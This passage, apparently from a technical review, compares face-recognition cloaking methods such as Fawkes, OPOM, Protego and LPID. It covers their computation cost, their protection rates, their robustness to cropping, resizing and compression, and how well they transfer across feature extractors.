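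The "zero" for a finished cloak excludes finding the face and fitting the pattern to it. Protego takes 93 milliseconds per photo, including bending the pattern to match the pose. Chow and colleagues call their protection with a finished P3-Mask "instant", which is reasonable because the method only subtracts a stored pattern.

The difference is largest for video. An hour of footage at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames, which would take FIM about 41 hours and AdvFaces 15 minutes. Protego would need 2.3 hours if it handled the frames one at a time, so it couldn't keep up with a live stream.

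### The protection given up for speed

Zhong and Deng found that per-photo cloaks protect better than personal ones. Liu and colleagues give average rates over six extractors, with an ArcFace surrogate:

| Kind of cloak | Method | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per-photo | LowKey | 89.6 |
| Per-photo | FIM | 89.2 |
| Per-photo | AdvFaces | 88.1 |
| Personal | AdvCloak, convex hull | 79.8 |
| Personal | OPOM, convex hull | 71.2 |
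| Universal | GAP | 27.6 |

The recognition system identified 10.4 percent of queries despite LowKey and 28.8 percent despite OPOM. Someone who switches from LowKey to OPOM saves a couple of seconds per photo, but the system identifies them nearly three times as often. Part of that gap may come from scaling the cloaks to equal strength, which probably weakened OPOM's. These rates again measure protection against matching by extractors that are already trained.

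AdvFaces weakens the case for personal cloaks more than LowKey does. It protects 8 points better than AdvCloak and takes only about 10 seconds longer for 1,000 photos. So speed is a weak reason to choose a personal cloak for someone who can run a generator on their own computer. Speed matters more on a slow phone or for long videos.

A generator takes computation to train, but one training run serves all users. A single pass through AdvCloak's 98,000 training photos takes about as many extractor gradients as making OPOM cloaks for 610 people. Training takes more than one pass, so a generator saves computation only if many people use it.

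### Why LPID starts again with every album

LPID, which Oh and colleagues designed to survive cropping and resizing, makes a separate noise pattern for each photo and none that a user could add to later photos. It numbers the people in an album and trains a surrogate model to tell them apart while it adjusts the noise. A new album has new photos and new numbers, so LPID runs the whole procedure again.

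It goes through the album 60 times. Each time, it takes 20 steps to improve the noise on a group of photos and one step to train the surrogate. For each photo, that makes

$$60\times(20+1)=1{,}260$$

gradient computations, of which 1,200 adjust the noise. An album of 1,000 photos needs 1.26 million, somewhat more than Fawkes. At 0.02 seconds each, this would take seven hours on a GPU, but LPID uses a smaller network as its surrogate, so the real time is probably shorter.

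Keeping the trained surrogate might mean that later albums take much less computation. The program could run just the 20 noise steps for each new photo, which would be one sixtieth of the noise work. Nobody seems to have tested whether such noise would protect equally well.

If an album shows only Alice, the surrogate can output only one name, so its answer is right from the start, the loss is zero, and the program has no gradient to follow. Alice would also need photos of other people, even if she publishes only her own.

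### Photos, servers and trust

Fawkes and LowKey need only the photos that the user wants to post. Making a personal cloak takes anywhere from one sample photo, for FaceCloak, to about a hundred, for P3-Mask. Protego used between 67 and 81 for each of the four celebrities that Wang and colleagues list as examples.

In the Protego test, the program had used three quarters of Bradley Cooper's gallery photos to make his cloak. The low recall therefore mostly shows how well a cloak protects the photos used to make it. A cloak made now might give weaker protection to pictures taken over the next ten years.

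Users who can't run the search themselves have to send their photos to someone else. Zhong and Deng argue that a personal cloak reduces this privacy risk because users upload photos only once, while a per-photo service receives every new picture. FaceCloak needs only one photo, and AdvCloak needs no upload because its generator runs on the user's own device.

A user who uploads only once must still trust the server, because it also has the finished pattern and could remove it from every picture the user later posts.

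The per-photo searches ran 4 to 12 times slower on a CPU than on a GPU, so an OPOM cloak might take 11 to 33 seconds on a CPU, which is tolerable for something a user does once. These timings don't really support Liu and colleagues' claim that OPOM "inevitably" requires an upload, or Yahn and colleagues' view that the search needs too much computation for a typical consumer device. FaceCloak's image generator may need a stronger machine, although its cloak search is shorter than OPOM's.

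### When the trainer changes the extractor

A trainer who switches to another extractor, perhaps one that is free to download, has to recompute the gallery. Computing each stored photo's new feature vector takes one forward pass and no gradients. If a GPU can process 1,000 faces per second, 100 GPUs would need about a week to process a gallery of 60 billion photos. This is a real expense, but a large company could afford it.

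A gradient computation usually takes about as much computing as three forward runs. Making a new Fawkes cloak therefore takes about 3,000 times as much computing as the trainer spends on the same photo. A new OPOM cloak takes as much as 480 forward runs for all of a person's photos, so for someone with more than 480 photos, it takes less computing than the trainer's update.

The comparison looks worse for the released Fawkes program. It had over 840,000 downloads by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). If each download were a user with 100 new photos, cloaking them at 60 seconds each would take about 160 years of computer time, spread over all those users. Our imaginary GPU could process the same photos in less than a day. Making OPOM cloaks for all those users would take 27 days on one GPU.

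New cloaks don't protect the copies of photos that a trainer has already stored. Users also may not know they need new cloaks, since a trainer has no reason to announce a change.

Developers must also supply a better surrogate. To make cloaks transfer well, Shan and colleagues trained each surrogate for ten more passes on photos with adversarial changes, using 100 search steps to change each photo. For an extractor trained on WebFace, this takes about 475 million gradient computations if the program makes new changes in every pass, which is as much work as cloaking 475,000 photos with Fawkes. The developers do this once for all users, but they must be willing to repeat it.

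In early 2021, Fawkes's developers reported signs that Microsoft's Azure service had trained against their cloaks, and they patched the program. The University of Chicago's computer science department, where they worked, described the contest as a "cat-and-mouse arms race". Each such round requires work from a few developers, and then every user has to install the update.

### Which tools can people run in late 2026?

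Fawkes is the most practical option for someone who doesn't program, but its developers no longer seem to maintain it. In early 2026, BGR found it still available for Windows, Mac and Linux, but last updated in May 2022. It has no phone version, so users have to move their pictures to a computer before posting them. The surrogates it uses to make cloaks are now at least four and a half years old.

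The program offers three levels of protection, and the stronger levels make more visible changes. According to the copy of its instructions in the OECD catalogue, the packaged version can't use a GPU. Users who want the extra speed of a GPU have to download the source code and install a different version of the software library it runs on.

Users also have no easy way to check the result. According to the instructions, scripts for testing the protection are coming "shortly". BGR suggests showing a chatbot the original and the cloaked photo and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test, because the two photos have the same clothes, pose and background, and a chatbot isn't the kind of system used to search a face gallery. A better test would be to build a small gallery from cloaked photos and search it with different, uncloaked ones, using several extractors.

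The newer methods exist mainly as research code. Zhong and Deng have published the code for OPOM, Wang and colleagues for Protego, and Yahn and colleagues for FaceCloak. The code can save a programmer a lot of work, but these aren't finished apps, and the researchers don't have to keep them updated. Protego dates from 2025 and FaceCloak from 2026, so their surrogates may be more useful than those in Fawkes. For most people, installing and maintaining this software will be harder than waiting a few seconds for a cloak.

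## What weakens a cloak in ordinary use?

A cloak can fail even if the trainer has never heard of cloaks and uses the extractor that Alice planned for. Friends and newspapers publish uncloaked photos of her. If all her own photos carry the same pattern, a search can match them with each other. Websites compress her photos, and recognition software crops and resizes them, which can weaken the cloak.

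### Photos that nobody cloaked

Shan and colleagues mixed cloaked and uncloaked photos of one person in a classifier's training set. They used FaceScrub photos and trained the classifier on top of the extractor that had produced the cloaks, keeping the extractor's weights fixed. Protection was complete when all of the person's training photos were cloaked, but fell below 39 percent once more than 15 percent of them were uncloaked.

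The classifier has to assign one name to two separate groups of feature vectors, one from Alice's cloaked photos and one from her clean ones. It can accept both groups, accept everything between them as well, or ignore the features that the cloak changed and rely on others that all her photos share. Any of these can let it recognise a clean photo of her.

If a system returns the name on the nearest gallery photo, one uncloaked photo can be enough to identify someone. Suppose the system maps Alice's real face to (0, 0), her cloaked photos to (4, 4), Bob to (1, 0) and an uncloaked newspaper photo of Alice to (0.2, 0.1). A street camera's picture of her at (0, 0) is 0.22 from the newspaper photo and 1 from Bob, so the system returns Alice. Posting more cloaked photos wouldn't prevent this match, because neither the newspaper photo nor the street camera's picture is cloaked.

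Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, searched for one person from FaceScrub with an already trained extractor, starting from a single cloaked photo of that person in the gallery. With a LowKey cloak, the system at first recognised 9.4 percent of the person's clean query photos. They added the recognised photos to the gallery and searched again, repeating this until they found no new matches, by which point the system had recognised 98.7 percent. With Fawkes, the figure rose from about 39 to 98.9 percent. Fan and colleagues have a determined tracker in mind, but any service that files the photos it recognises could unintentionally weaken a cloak in the same way.

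Shan and colleagues suggest supplying the trainer with many cloaked photos to reduce the share that are uncloaked. If ten uncloaked photos of Alice are online, she needs 57 cloaked ones to bring that share down to 15 percent, and 190 to bring it down to 5 percent. At 15 percent, protection had dropped to roughly 39 percent. She can also remove her name from friends' pictures, although Shan and colleagues warn that a third party might restore the labels by comparing lists of friends.

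### A second account with Alice's features

The more inventive remedy is a Sybil account, a second account that Alice secretly controls. It shows photos of somebody else, perhaps with a computer-generated face. Fawkes alters these photos so that their features match Alice's real ones, using its usual search with Alice as the target. The search uses uncloaked photos of Alice, but she doesn't have to publish them.

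Suppose the second account is called Dora. The area around (0, 0) now holds a few leaked photos labelled "Alice" and many labelled "Dora". A classifier that has to separate the two names will probably assign much of that area to "Dora", and would then label a street camera's picture of Alice as "Dora".

With one Dora photo for each of Alice's cloaked photos, protection stayed above 87 percent as long as the uncloaked share was under 31 percent. Doubling the number of Dora photos raised protection by 5.5 percent. These results assume that Alice knows the trainer's extractor. When Shan and colleagues optimised the Dora photos for four candidate extractors together and let the trainer use any one of them, average protection stayed above 65 percent over the same range of uncloaked shares.

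All of these tests used a fitted classifier. In a nearest-photo search, a Dora photo helps only if it is closer to the query than every leaked photo, and a service that shows a list of candidates may well include the leaked photo too. The second account also helps only if the trainer scrapes it and fails to connect it with Alice. Shan and colleagues mention a friend's pictures as another possible source for the account, which seems unwise, because the system could then identify Alice as the friend whenever she appears on camera.

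### Why photos with the same cloak match each other

A personal cloak moves all of Alice's photos in roughly the same direction. If $s$ is that shared shift, two of her cloaked photos have approximately the vectors

$$\Phi(x_1+\delta)\approx\Phi(x_1)+s\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Phi(x_2+\delta)\approx\Phi(x_2)+s$$

If two photos have the same shift, it cancels when a system subtracts one photo's vector from the other's, so the distance between them doesn't change. Cosine similarity can even make them more alike. Suppose the uncloaked vectors are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which have a similarity of 0.5. A shift of (0, −3) moves them to (1, −3) and (0.5, −2.13). The similarity between the first cloaked photo and the second uncloaked one drops to −0.66, as Alice intended, but the similarity between the two cloaked photos rises to 0.996.

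Zhong and Deng found this effect with OPOM. They made cloaks using a Softmax surrogate, added them to the query photos, and matched the photos with an ArcFace extractor. Top-1 protection was 78.0 percent when the gallery photo was uncloaked and 20.1 percent when it carried the same cloak as the query. With a CosFace extractor, protection fell from 70.2 to 9.3 percent.

Computing a new cloak for every photo doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Fan and colleagues also tested per-photo methods on queries, and compared an uncloaked gallery photo with one protected by the same method:

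| Per-photo method | Uncloaked photo in the gallery | Protected photo in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, pixel noise | 28.5 | 48.3 |
| TIP-IM, pixel noise | 13.8 | 40.6 |
| Clip2Protect, artificial makeup | 33.8 | 80.4 |
| DiffAM, artificial makeup | 26.7 | 82.4 |

*Percentage of one person's protected queries that the system recognised, from Fan and colleagues. Lower is better for the person. The extractor was already trained.*

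The makeup methods weaken most, probably because they steer every photo towards the same other face. When Fan and colleagues gave each photo a different face to imitate, the recognition rate for DiffAM fell from 98.1 to 79.7 percent in the test where recognised photos join the gallery. Their method, DivTrackee, also penalises each new photo for resembling earlier protected photos, and they report that it raises protection by more than 40 percent. Fawkes picks a single target person for all of a user's photos, so it may share the makeup methods' weakness.

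### What several cloaks gain and lose

Zhong and Deng's remedy, several cloaks per person that also push her photos away from each other, depends on how many cloaks she has.

| Cloaks per person | ArcFace, uncloaked gallery | ArcFace, cloaked gallery | Six extractors, uncloaked gallery | Six extractors, cloaked gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 20.1 | 74.2 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 82.8 | 61.0 | 77.5 |
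| 10 | 54.7 | 81.4 | 49.5 | 75.9 |

*Top-1 protection rate in percent with a Softmax surrogate, from Zhong and Deng; averages calculated from their results. With one cloak, query and gallery share it. With five or ten, they carry different ones.*

Using five cloaks almost eliminates the damage from reuse, but lowers protection against uncloaked gallery photos by about 13 points. Using ten lowers it by about 25 points and brings no further benefit. The cloaks in a set of ten also vary more in strength, so some protect far less than the average.

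The cloaked-gallery figures for five and ten cloaks apply only if the query and the gallery photo have different cloaks. Suppose Alice picks one of her five cloaks at random for each picture, and a gallery holds 20 of her pictures. The chance that at least one has the same cloak as a new query is $1-0.8^{20}$, or 99 percent. With ten cloaks it is still 88 percent. She would do better to assign one cloak to each account or each year. Pictures with the same cloak would still match each other, but they would be less likely to match her other pictures.

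### Protego pushes protected photos apart

Protego, by Wang and colleagues, still uses one pattern per person, but the pattern is meant to give each photo a different wrong vector, so that cloaked photos don't match uncloaked photos or each other.

Protego's pattern is laid out on a flat map of the face, where each point always stands for the same spot, such as the tip of the nose. For each new photo, a network called SMIRK estimates which point of the map each pixel shows. Protego then subtracts the pattern's value at that point from the pixel, so the part made for Alice's nose stays on her nose when she turns her head.

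To compute the pattern, the program takes four of Alice's photos at a time, applies the current pattern to them, and measures the result on several surrogate extractors. It can trace every change in the features back through the lookup to a point on the map, so it adjusts the map itself. Leaving out a penalty for visible change, it tries to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{F\in\mathcal F}\log\det G_F\;+\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|\,|B|}\sum_{F\in\mathcal F}\sum_{x\in B}\mathrm{sim}\big(F(x),\,F(x')\big)$$

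where $\mathcal F$ is the set of surrogates, $B$ the group of four photos, and $x'$ the cloaked version of $x$. The second term is the average similarity between cloaked photos and their originals, so reducing it does the ordinary work of a cloak.

The first term is new. $G_F$ is a table of the dot products between the feature vectors of the cloaked photos, and its determinant measures how much space those vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$. If $c$ is 0.99, the determinant is about 0.02 and the penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the determinant, is 3.9. The penalty is only 0.29 at $c=0.5$, and zero when the vectors are at right angles. Separating photos that are almost identical to the extractor therefore reduces the penalty most. Wang and colleagues describe the aim as making extractors hypersensitive, so that a slightly different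 smile produces a very different vector.

| What carries a Protego cloak | FaceScrub | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.68 | 70.09 |
| Only the queries or only the user's gallery photos | at most 1.05 | at most 2.22 |
| Both | 18.09 | 20.00 |
| Both, without the term that pushes photos apart | 78.52 | not reported |
| Both, without fitting the pattern to the pose | 20.51 | not reported |

*Average recall in percent for 20 celebrities in each of two photo collections, from Wang and colleagues. Lower is better. The extractor was already trained.*

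Without the separating term, cloaks on both sides are worse than no cloaks. In the vector example above, a shared shift likewise made two photos more alike. Fitting the pattern to the pose adds only 2.4 points of protection, so its main benefit is making the cloak look natural on a turned head, especially in video.

Wang and colleagues call tests that cloak only the queries or only the gallery "easy but unrealistic", partly because a gallery built from the web would probably contain both cloaked and uncloaked photos. But for someone worried about street cameras, uncloaked queries are the more relevant test. Recall for cloaked queries stayed low as the researchers increased the cloaked share of the gallery from 0% to 100%, but Protego is no better than Fawkes at preventing a match between an uncloaked query and an uncloaked newspaper photo.

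### What cropping and resizing remove

Shortcut noise is designed for a network that trains on the photo as posted. In practice, the trainer crops the photo to the face, which may be 50 pixels wide in a holiday picture, and this removes most of the noise. Resizing then blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine-grained noise but keeps broader patterns. For example, halving the width by averaging pairs of pixels turns a row of noise of +8, −8, +8, −8 into 0, 0, but turns +8, +8, −8, −8 into +8, −8, which is still at full strength.

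LPID, the method of Oh and colleagues, includes both steps in the search for the noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(T(x_i+m_i\odot\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 inside the face box and 0 elsewhere, so the noise stays on the face. $T$ crops the image to the box and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The rest is the objective for error-minimising noise, with a limit of 8 brightness steps. Because $T$ only selects and averages pixels, $T(x+\delta)=T(x)+T(\delta)$. Changes that cancel out in the resize don't reach the surrogate and can't reduce the loss, so the objective doesn't favour them.

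Oh and colleagues report that 93 percent of LPID's noise energy lies in the frequencies that a resize can keep, compared with 33 percent for noise made without $T$. The exact shares are hard to interpret because the paper's limit is half the face's width in pixels, or 50 waves across a face of 100 pixels, and such a face can hardly contain finer detail. Their experiment testing the method's parts separately is better evidence. For 50 people and a resize to 112 pixels, the trainer's accuracy was 71.1 percent without noise and 70.3 percent with noise over the whole picture. Restricting the noise to the face lowered it to 25.4 percent, and computing the noise through $T$ lowered it to 2.3 percent, about the level of guessing.

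The main test measured protection against training. It used WebFace faces between 50 and 200 pixels wide, pasted onto pictures of places. The trainer cropped and resized the faces, then trained a classifier from scratch to tell 25 people apart, all of them protected. Random guessing would give 4 percent accuracy.

| Noise | Resize to 224 | Resize to 112 | Resize to 112, then blur | JPEG, then resize to 112 |
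|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Error-minimising, whole picture | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 70.3 |
| Error-minimising, face only | 24.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| REM, face only | 36.9 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| LPID | 4.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 20.8 |

*Trainer's accuracy on clean photos in percent, from Oh and colleagues. REM is shortcut noise made to withstand a training method that resists small pixel changes.*

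REM gives some protection if the trainer resizes faces to 224 pixels and none at 112, and the user doesn't know which size the trainer will use. LPID works at both sizes, even though the program computed its noise only for 224. It also works on ordinary WebFace portraits without a pasted background, where the trainer's accuracy was 6.3 percent. LPID's broader patterns may be somewhat easier to see, since they score 0.161 on a measure of perceived difference, compared with 0.104 for the usual error-minimising noise.

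The trainer in this test was weak. It recognised only 73 percent of photos even without any noise, and it had to distinguish only 25 people. It was also trained from scratch, which is the setting that suits shortcut noise best. The crop was easy to predict because LPID had the exact face box. Real detectors draw slightly different boxes and usually rotate the face until the eyes are level, but $T$ doesn't include rotation.

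### What compression removes

Most photo sites recompress uploads as JPEGs. JPEG describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, so faint ones can vanish. In the main test, compression at quality 85 raised the trainer's accuracy with LPID from 6.8 to 20.8 percent. LPID still protected far better than the alternatives, but Oh and colleagues say these sites usually compress at a quality of about 70 to 85, so they tested the mild end of the range.

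They regard this as a weakness of all noise with a small pixel budget. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) supports this view for the original error-minimising noise. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with this noise reached 10.1 percent accuracy. When the trainer first compressed the pictures, accuracy was 87.8 percent at quality 50 and 84.8 percent at quality 10. Clean pictures with the same compression gave 90.9 and 85.2 percent, so hardly any protection remained. However, these are tiny pictures of objects, and the compression was much stronger than on a photo site.

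This weakness may be avoidable. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads shortcut noise over all frequencies instead of one band, and reports model accuracy close to guessing over a wide range of JPEG qualities. Combining this with LPID's crop and resize would be an obvious next experiment.

Cloaks that shift features seem to withstand compression better than those that add shortcut noise. Shan and colleagues altered Fawkes photos before fitting a classifier, using the same feature extractor for the cloaks and the classifier. Protection stayed above 98 percent after blurring and at 100 percent after adding noise. Strong JPEG compression reduced protection, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy on other people even more. In Wang and colleagues' test of Protego, where both photos in each comparison were cloaked, filtering, compression and resizing hardly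 changed recall. This is probably because a weakened feature shift can still leave a stranger as the closest match, while shortcut noise has to remain easier to learn than the face.

A cloak's durability varies with the extractor. Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak under noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness and contrast. It largely kept its effect, but blur weakened it less against a CosFace extractor than against some others. A user who wants to check a cloak should therefore post the photo, download it again, and test that copy on several extractors.

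## Does a cloak work when the trainer uses a different feature extractor?

A cloak often works on an extractor it wasn't computed on, but usually less well. In the better tests, protection on unfamiliar extractors stays above 90 percent. In one of the worst, it falls from 100 percent on the extractors used to compute the cloak to 11 percent on a network of a different design. Users can improve their chances a lot by computing the cloak on several dissimilar extractors.

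### Why a shift can shrink

Networks that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, which is why a cloak can transfer at all. But a cloak search doesn't look for shared weaknesses. It uses whatever moves the surrogate's feature vector most, and part of that is peculiar to the surrogate. For a small cloak $\delta$, the shift is roughly

$$\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\approx M\,\delta$$

where $M$ is a table of how much each number in the feature vector changes when each pixel becomes one step brighter. The program fits $\delta$ to the surrogate's table, and the trainer's extractor has a different one.

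Suppose four pixels affect one number in the feature vector. In the surrogate, brightening them by one step changes that number by +2, −1, +3 and −2. With a limit of 8 steps per pixel, the program brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the other two, for a shift of 8 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 64. In the trainer's extractor, the effects are +2, +1, −1 and −2. The same cloak now produces a shift of only 8 × (2 − 1 − 1 + 2) = 16, because the changes to the second and third pixels lower the number instead of raising it. A cloak made for this extractor would produce a shift of 48.

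A quarter of the intended shift may still protect Alice if some stranger's photos are close to her real face.

### Fawkes with adversarially trained surrogates

Shan and colleagues found that their first cloaks moved photos little in another extractor's feature space, although they illustrate this with a plot and give no protection rate. To address this, they used adversarial training, in which they continued to train the surrogate on photos with small pixel changes designed to mislead it. To keep recognising people in such photos, the surrogate has to react less to faint patterns that have nothing to do with the face. A cloak search can then no longer rely on those patterns and has to change things that other face extractors probably react to as well.

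The researchers tested four extractors, which combined two network designs, Inception-ResNet and DenseNet, with two collections of training photos, WebFace and VGGFace2. They made cloaks with an adversarially trained version of one extractor, then fitted a classifier to an ordinary version of another that differed in design, training photos or both. Across two sets of celebrity photos, this gave 24 results. Protection was 100 percent in 20 of them and 95 to 99 percent in the other four. It was also 100 percent when the trainer built a network from scratch on WebFace and the cloaks came from an extractor trained on VGGFace2.

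The released program did much worse in outside tests. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the first public release with a nearest-photo search on already trained extractors. The cloaks raised the error rate substantially only on the release's own surrogate, an Inception-ResNet trained on WebFace. They failed on FaceNet, which in this test was an Inception-ResNet trained on VGGFace2. Shan and colleagues had reported 100 percent protection for what looks like nearly the same pair of extractors. One difference is that Shan and colleagues fitted a classifier instead of searching for the nearest photo. The release's surrogate may also transfer less well than the ones in their paper.

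Cherepanova and colleagues ran Fawkes at its strongest setting against eight extractors of their own, again by matching photos. With cloaks, the right person came first for 71 to 78 percent of clean queries, compared with about 96 percent without them. The right person still appeared among the first 50 results almost as often as without cloaks.

Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, switched to a surrogate trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of over five million photos. According to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, its cloaks also worked on FaceNet and two other established extractors. So the method can transfer between finished extractors without a fitted classifier, but how well it transfers depends heavily on the surrogate.

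### Microsoft, Amazon and Face++

Commercial services are a hard test because outsiders don't know which feature extractors they use. For their 2020 test of three such services, Shan and colleagues made one set of cloaks with an ordinary Inception-ResNet and another with an adversarially trained version of the same model.

| Service | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
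| Microsoft Azure | 100 | 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34 | 100 |
| Face++ | 0 | 100 |

*Protection rate in percent, from Shan and colleagues.*

The gain on Amazon and Face++ is large, but all the photos show one co-author. Each service received 32 queries, so Amazon's 34 percent is 11 missed queries. Another person's face might give quite different results. The kind of protection also varies, since Amazon compares photos without training on them, while Microsoft's service requires customers to run a training step after uploading. Nobody outside Microsoft can see whether that step changes the extractor or only a classifier on top of it.

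Before Fawkes 1.0 came out, Cherepanova and colleagues repeated the test on Amazon and Microsoft with 100 people from FaceScrub. The Amazon gallery also contained photos of other people as distractors, while the Microsoft gallery contained only photos of FaceScrub's 530 people.

| Where the right person appeared | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first place | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
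| Amazon, first 50 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, first place | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

*Clean queries for which the service found the right person, in percent, from Cherepanova and colleagues. Lower is better for the person.*

Fawkes users were still recognised about three times out of four. A larger gallery can't explain the drop in protection from the 2020 results, because more strangers should make a wrong match more likely. The way the services decide on a match might explain part of it. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the 2020 gallery contained only 50 images. If these were all photos of the co-author, the service couldn't return anyone else, and a cloak succeeded whenever the similarity fell below the minimum for a match. A modest shift could achieve that and still leave Alice's own photos closer to her than anyone else's, so a service that picks the closest match from a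 gallery full of strangers would still identify her.

LowKey's results are much better, but they come from small photos. Cherepanova and colleagues also tested full-size pictures of ten people, with 20 queries each. Amazon put the right person first for 11 percent of queries and among the first 50 for 32.5 percent, while Microsoft recognised no one. The researchers blame the weaker protection on the services' own face detection, straightening and resizing, which alter large photos more. Cloaks made with 10 search steps instead of 50 protected far less well, with Microsoft recognising 75.5 percent, compared with 86 percent without a cloak.

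Cloaks also protect better when fewer photos of a person are online. With five gallery photos per person instead of about 17, Amazon's figure for the first 50 places fell from 32.5 to 11 percent. Each extra photo gives the service another chance to find one whose cloak transferred badly.

Zhong and Deng tried OPOM on Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, using five photos of each of 50 people. A single surrogate trained on WebFace wasn't good enough, so they used surrogates trained on three collections. The average similarity between photos of the same person then dropped considerably. This tested whether two photos match, and doesn't give a protection rate for a search through a gallery.

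These experiments all date from 2020 to 2022, and the services may have replaced their extractors since.

### OPOM on six extractors

OPOM's main results give a better idea of how much a cloak's effect varies between extractors, because Zhong and Deng report each extractor separately. Their surrogates were three ResNet-50 networks, all trained on WebFace but with different losses. Zhong and Deng used six already trained extractors to match cloaked queries against a clean gallery.

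| Extractor doing the recognition | ArcFace surrogate | CosFace surrogate | Softmax surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 86.5 | 86.6 | 78.0 |
| SFace | 82.7 | 83.0 | 76.1 |
| SENet | 79.3 | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| CosFace | 76.8 | 79.5 | 70.2 |
| MobileNet | 70.5 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| Inception-ResNet | 63.2 | 56.8 | 58.7 |

*Top-1 protection rate in percent for convex-hull cloaks on Privacy-Commons, from Zhong and Deng.*

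With an ArcFace surrogate, the same cloaked photos prevent identification in 63.2 to 86.5 percent of attempts, depending on the trainer's feature extractor. On celebrity photos, the range is 44.9 to 69.9 percent.

The ArcFace, CosFace and SFace extractors differ in their training loss, while SENet, MobileNet and Inception-ResNet differ in network design. With an ArcFace surrogate, protection averages 82 percent on the first three and 71 percent on the other three. With a CosFace surrogate, the averages are 83 and 64 percent. Both results suggest that changing the network design reduces protection more than changing the loss.

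The Softmax column doesn't fit this pattern, since its averages are 75 and 74 percent. This is possibly because the three networks with other designs also used a Softmax loss, in which case the other two surrogates would differ from them in both design and loss. Some extractors are also harder to fool. Cloaks work least well against Inception-ResNet with every surrogate, and cloaks made on the CosFace surrogate work better against ArcFace than against CosFace.

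### Design, loss or training data?

To find out which difference matters most, an experiment has to change one at a time. Cherepanova and colleagues did this for design and loss. They trained all eight of their extractors on MS-Celeb-1M, covering every combination of two designs (ResNet and a variant called IR), two depths (50 and 152 layers) and two losses (ArcFace and CosFace). Then they made LowKey cloaks on each extractor and tested them on all the others. Averaging the pairs that differ in only one respect gives:

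| Difference between surrogate and trainer's extractor | Right person among the first 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Depth | 10.3 |
| Loss | 11.6 |
| Design | 29.2 |

*Percentage of clean queries, calculated from the results of Cherepanova and colleagues. Each row averages eight results. Lower is better for the person.*

Changing the network's design weakens a cloak about two and a half times as much as changing the loss. Protection also depends on which network makes the cloak and which one the trainer uses. When the 50-layer IR network with CosFace loss made the cloaks, the ArcFace version found the right person for 4.9 percent of queries, compared with 22.2 percent when the two networks swapped roles. The deeper networks were generally better surrogates and were also harder to fool.

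The best evidence on training data comes from an experiment that Chow and colleagues ran for another purpose. They computed personal cloaks on two closely related networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, both trained on MS-Celeb-1M. They then put the cloaked photos in the gallery and searched it with 123 clean queries. All their extractors were trained with the ArcFace loss.

| Trainer's extractor | Trained on | What differs from the surrogates | Protection rate |
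|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MS-Celeb-1M | depth | 100 |
| ResNet100 | MS-Celeb-1M | depth | 80.5 |
| ResNet50 | WebFace600K | depth, training photos | 73.2 |
| ResNet50 | Glint360K | depth, training photos | 60.2 |
| ResNet50 | VGGFace2 | depth, training photos | 55.3 |
| EfficientNet | MS-Celeb-1M | design | 11.4 |

*Protection rates in percent, from Chow and colleagues.*

Among the ResNet50 networks, the cloaks were 27 to 45 points less effective when the network was trained on different photos from the surrogates. The cloaks almost completely failed on the EfficientNet, even though it was trained on the same photos as the surrogates.

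Both experiments suggest that differences in network design are the biggest obstacle, though the second includes only one network that isn't a ResNet. Training data appears to come next, but its rank relative to the loss function is less certain because neither study varied both, and the studies used different cloaks and measures. Extractors with different designs can still respond similarly to a cloak. For example, OPOM's cloaks lost far less effectiveness on SENet than P3-Mask's did on EfficientNet.

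### Momentum and dropout

Two methods improve transfer from a single surrogate without requiring a new one. Momentum carries information from one search step to the next. In OPOM, the program adds up the gradients of all steps so far, each scaled to the same length:

$$g_{N+1}=g_N+\frac{\nabla J}{\|\nabla J\|}$$

where $J$ is the total distance from the person's region. It then changes each pixel according to the sign of $g_{N+1}$. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 in three successive steps. Without momentum, the program brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again. With momentum, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so it brightens the pixel every time. Directions that keep coming back win over passing ones, which may depend more on accidents of the surrogate.

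Zhong and Deng introduced the other method, random dropout in the surrogate, in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020). At each step, the program sets a new random selection of the outputs of the surrogate's convolutional layers to zero. In effect, the cloak is being optimized against a slightly different network each time, so a cloak that depends on a few particular units stops working when those units are switched off. Dropout is usually used to train a network, but here the surrogate is already trained and only the cloak changes.

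Zhong and Deng measured only the combined gain from the two methods. With an ArcFace surrogate and the convex hull, protection for ordinary people rose from 63.2 to 72.0 percent against Inception-ResNet, from 70.5 to 81.2 percent against MobileNet, and from 86.5 to 90.7 percent against ArcFace. The average over all six extractors rose by seven points. With a Softmax surrogate, the gains were only 2 to 4 points.

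The program still computes one gradient per photo at each step, so these gains take hardly any extra computation. Protection still differs between extractors, though. Even with both methods, Inception-ResNet identifies the person in 28 percent of attempts.

### Several surrogates at once

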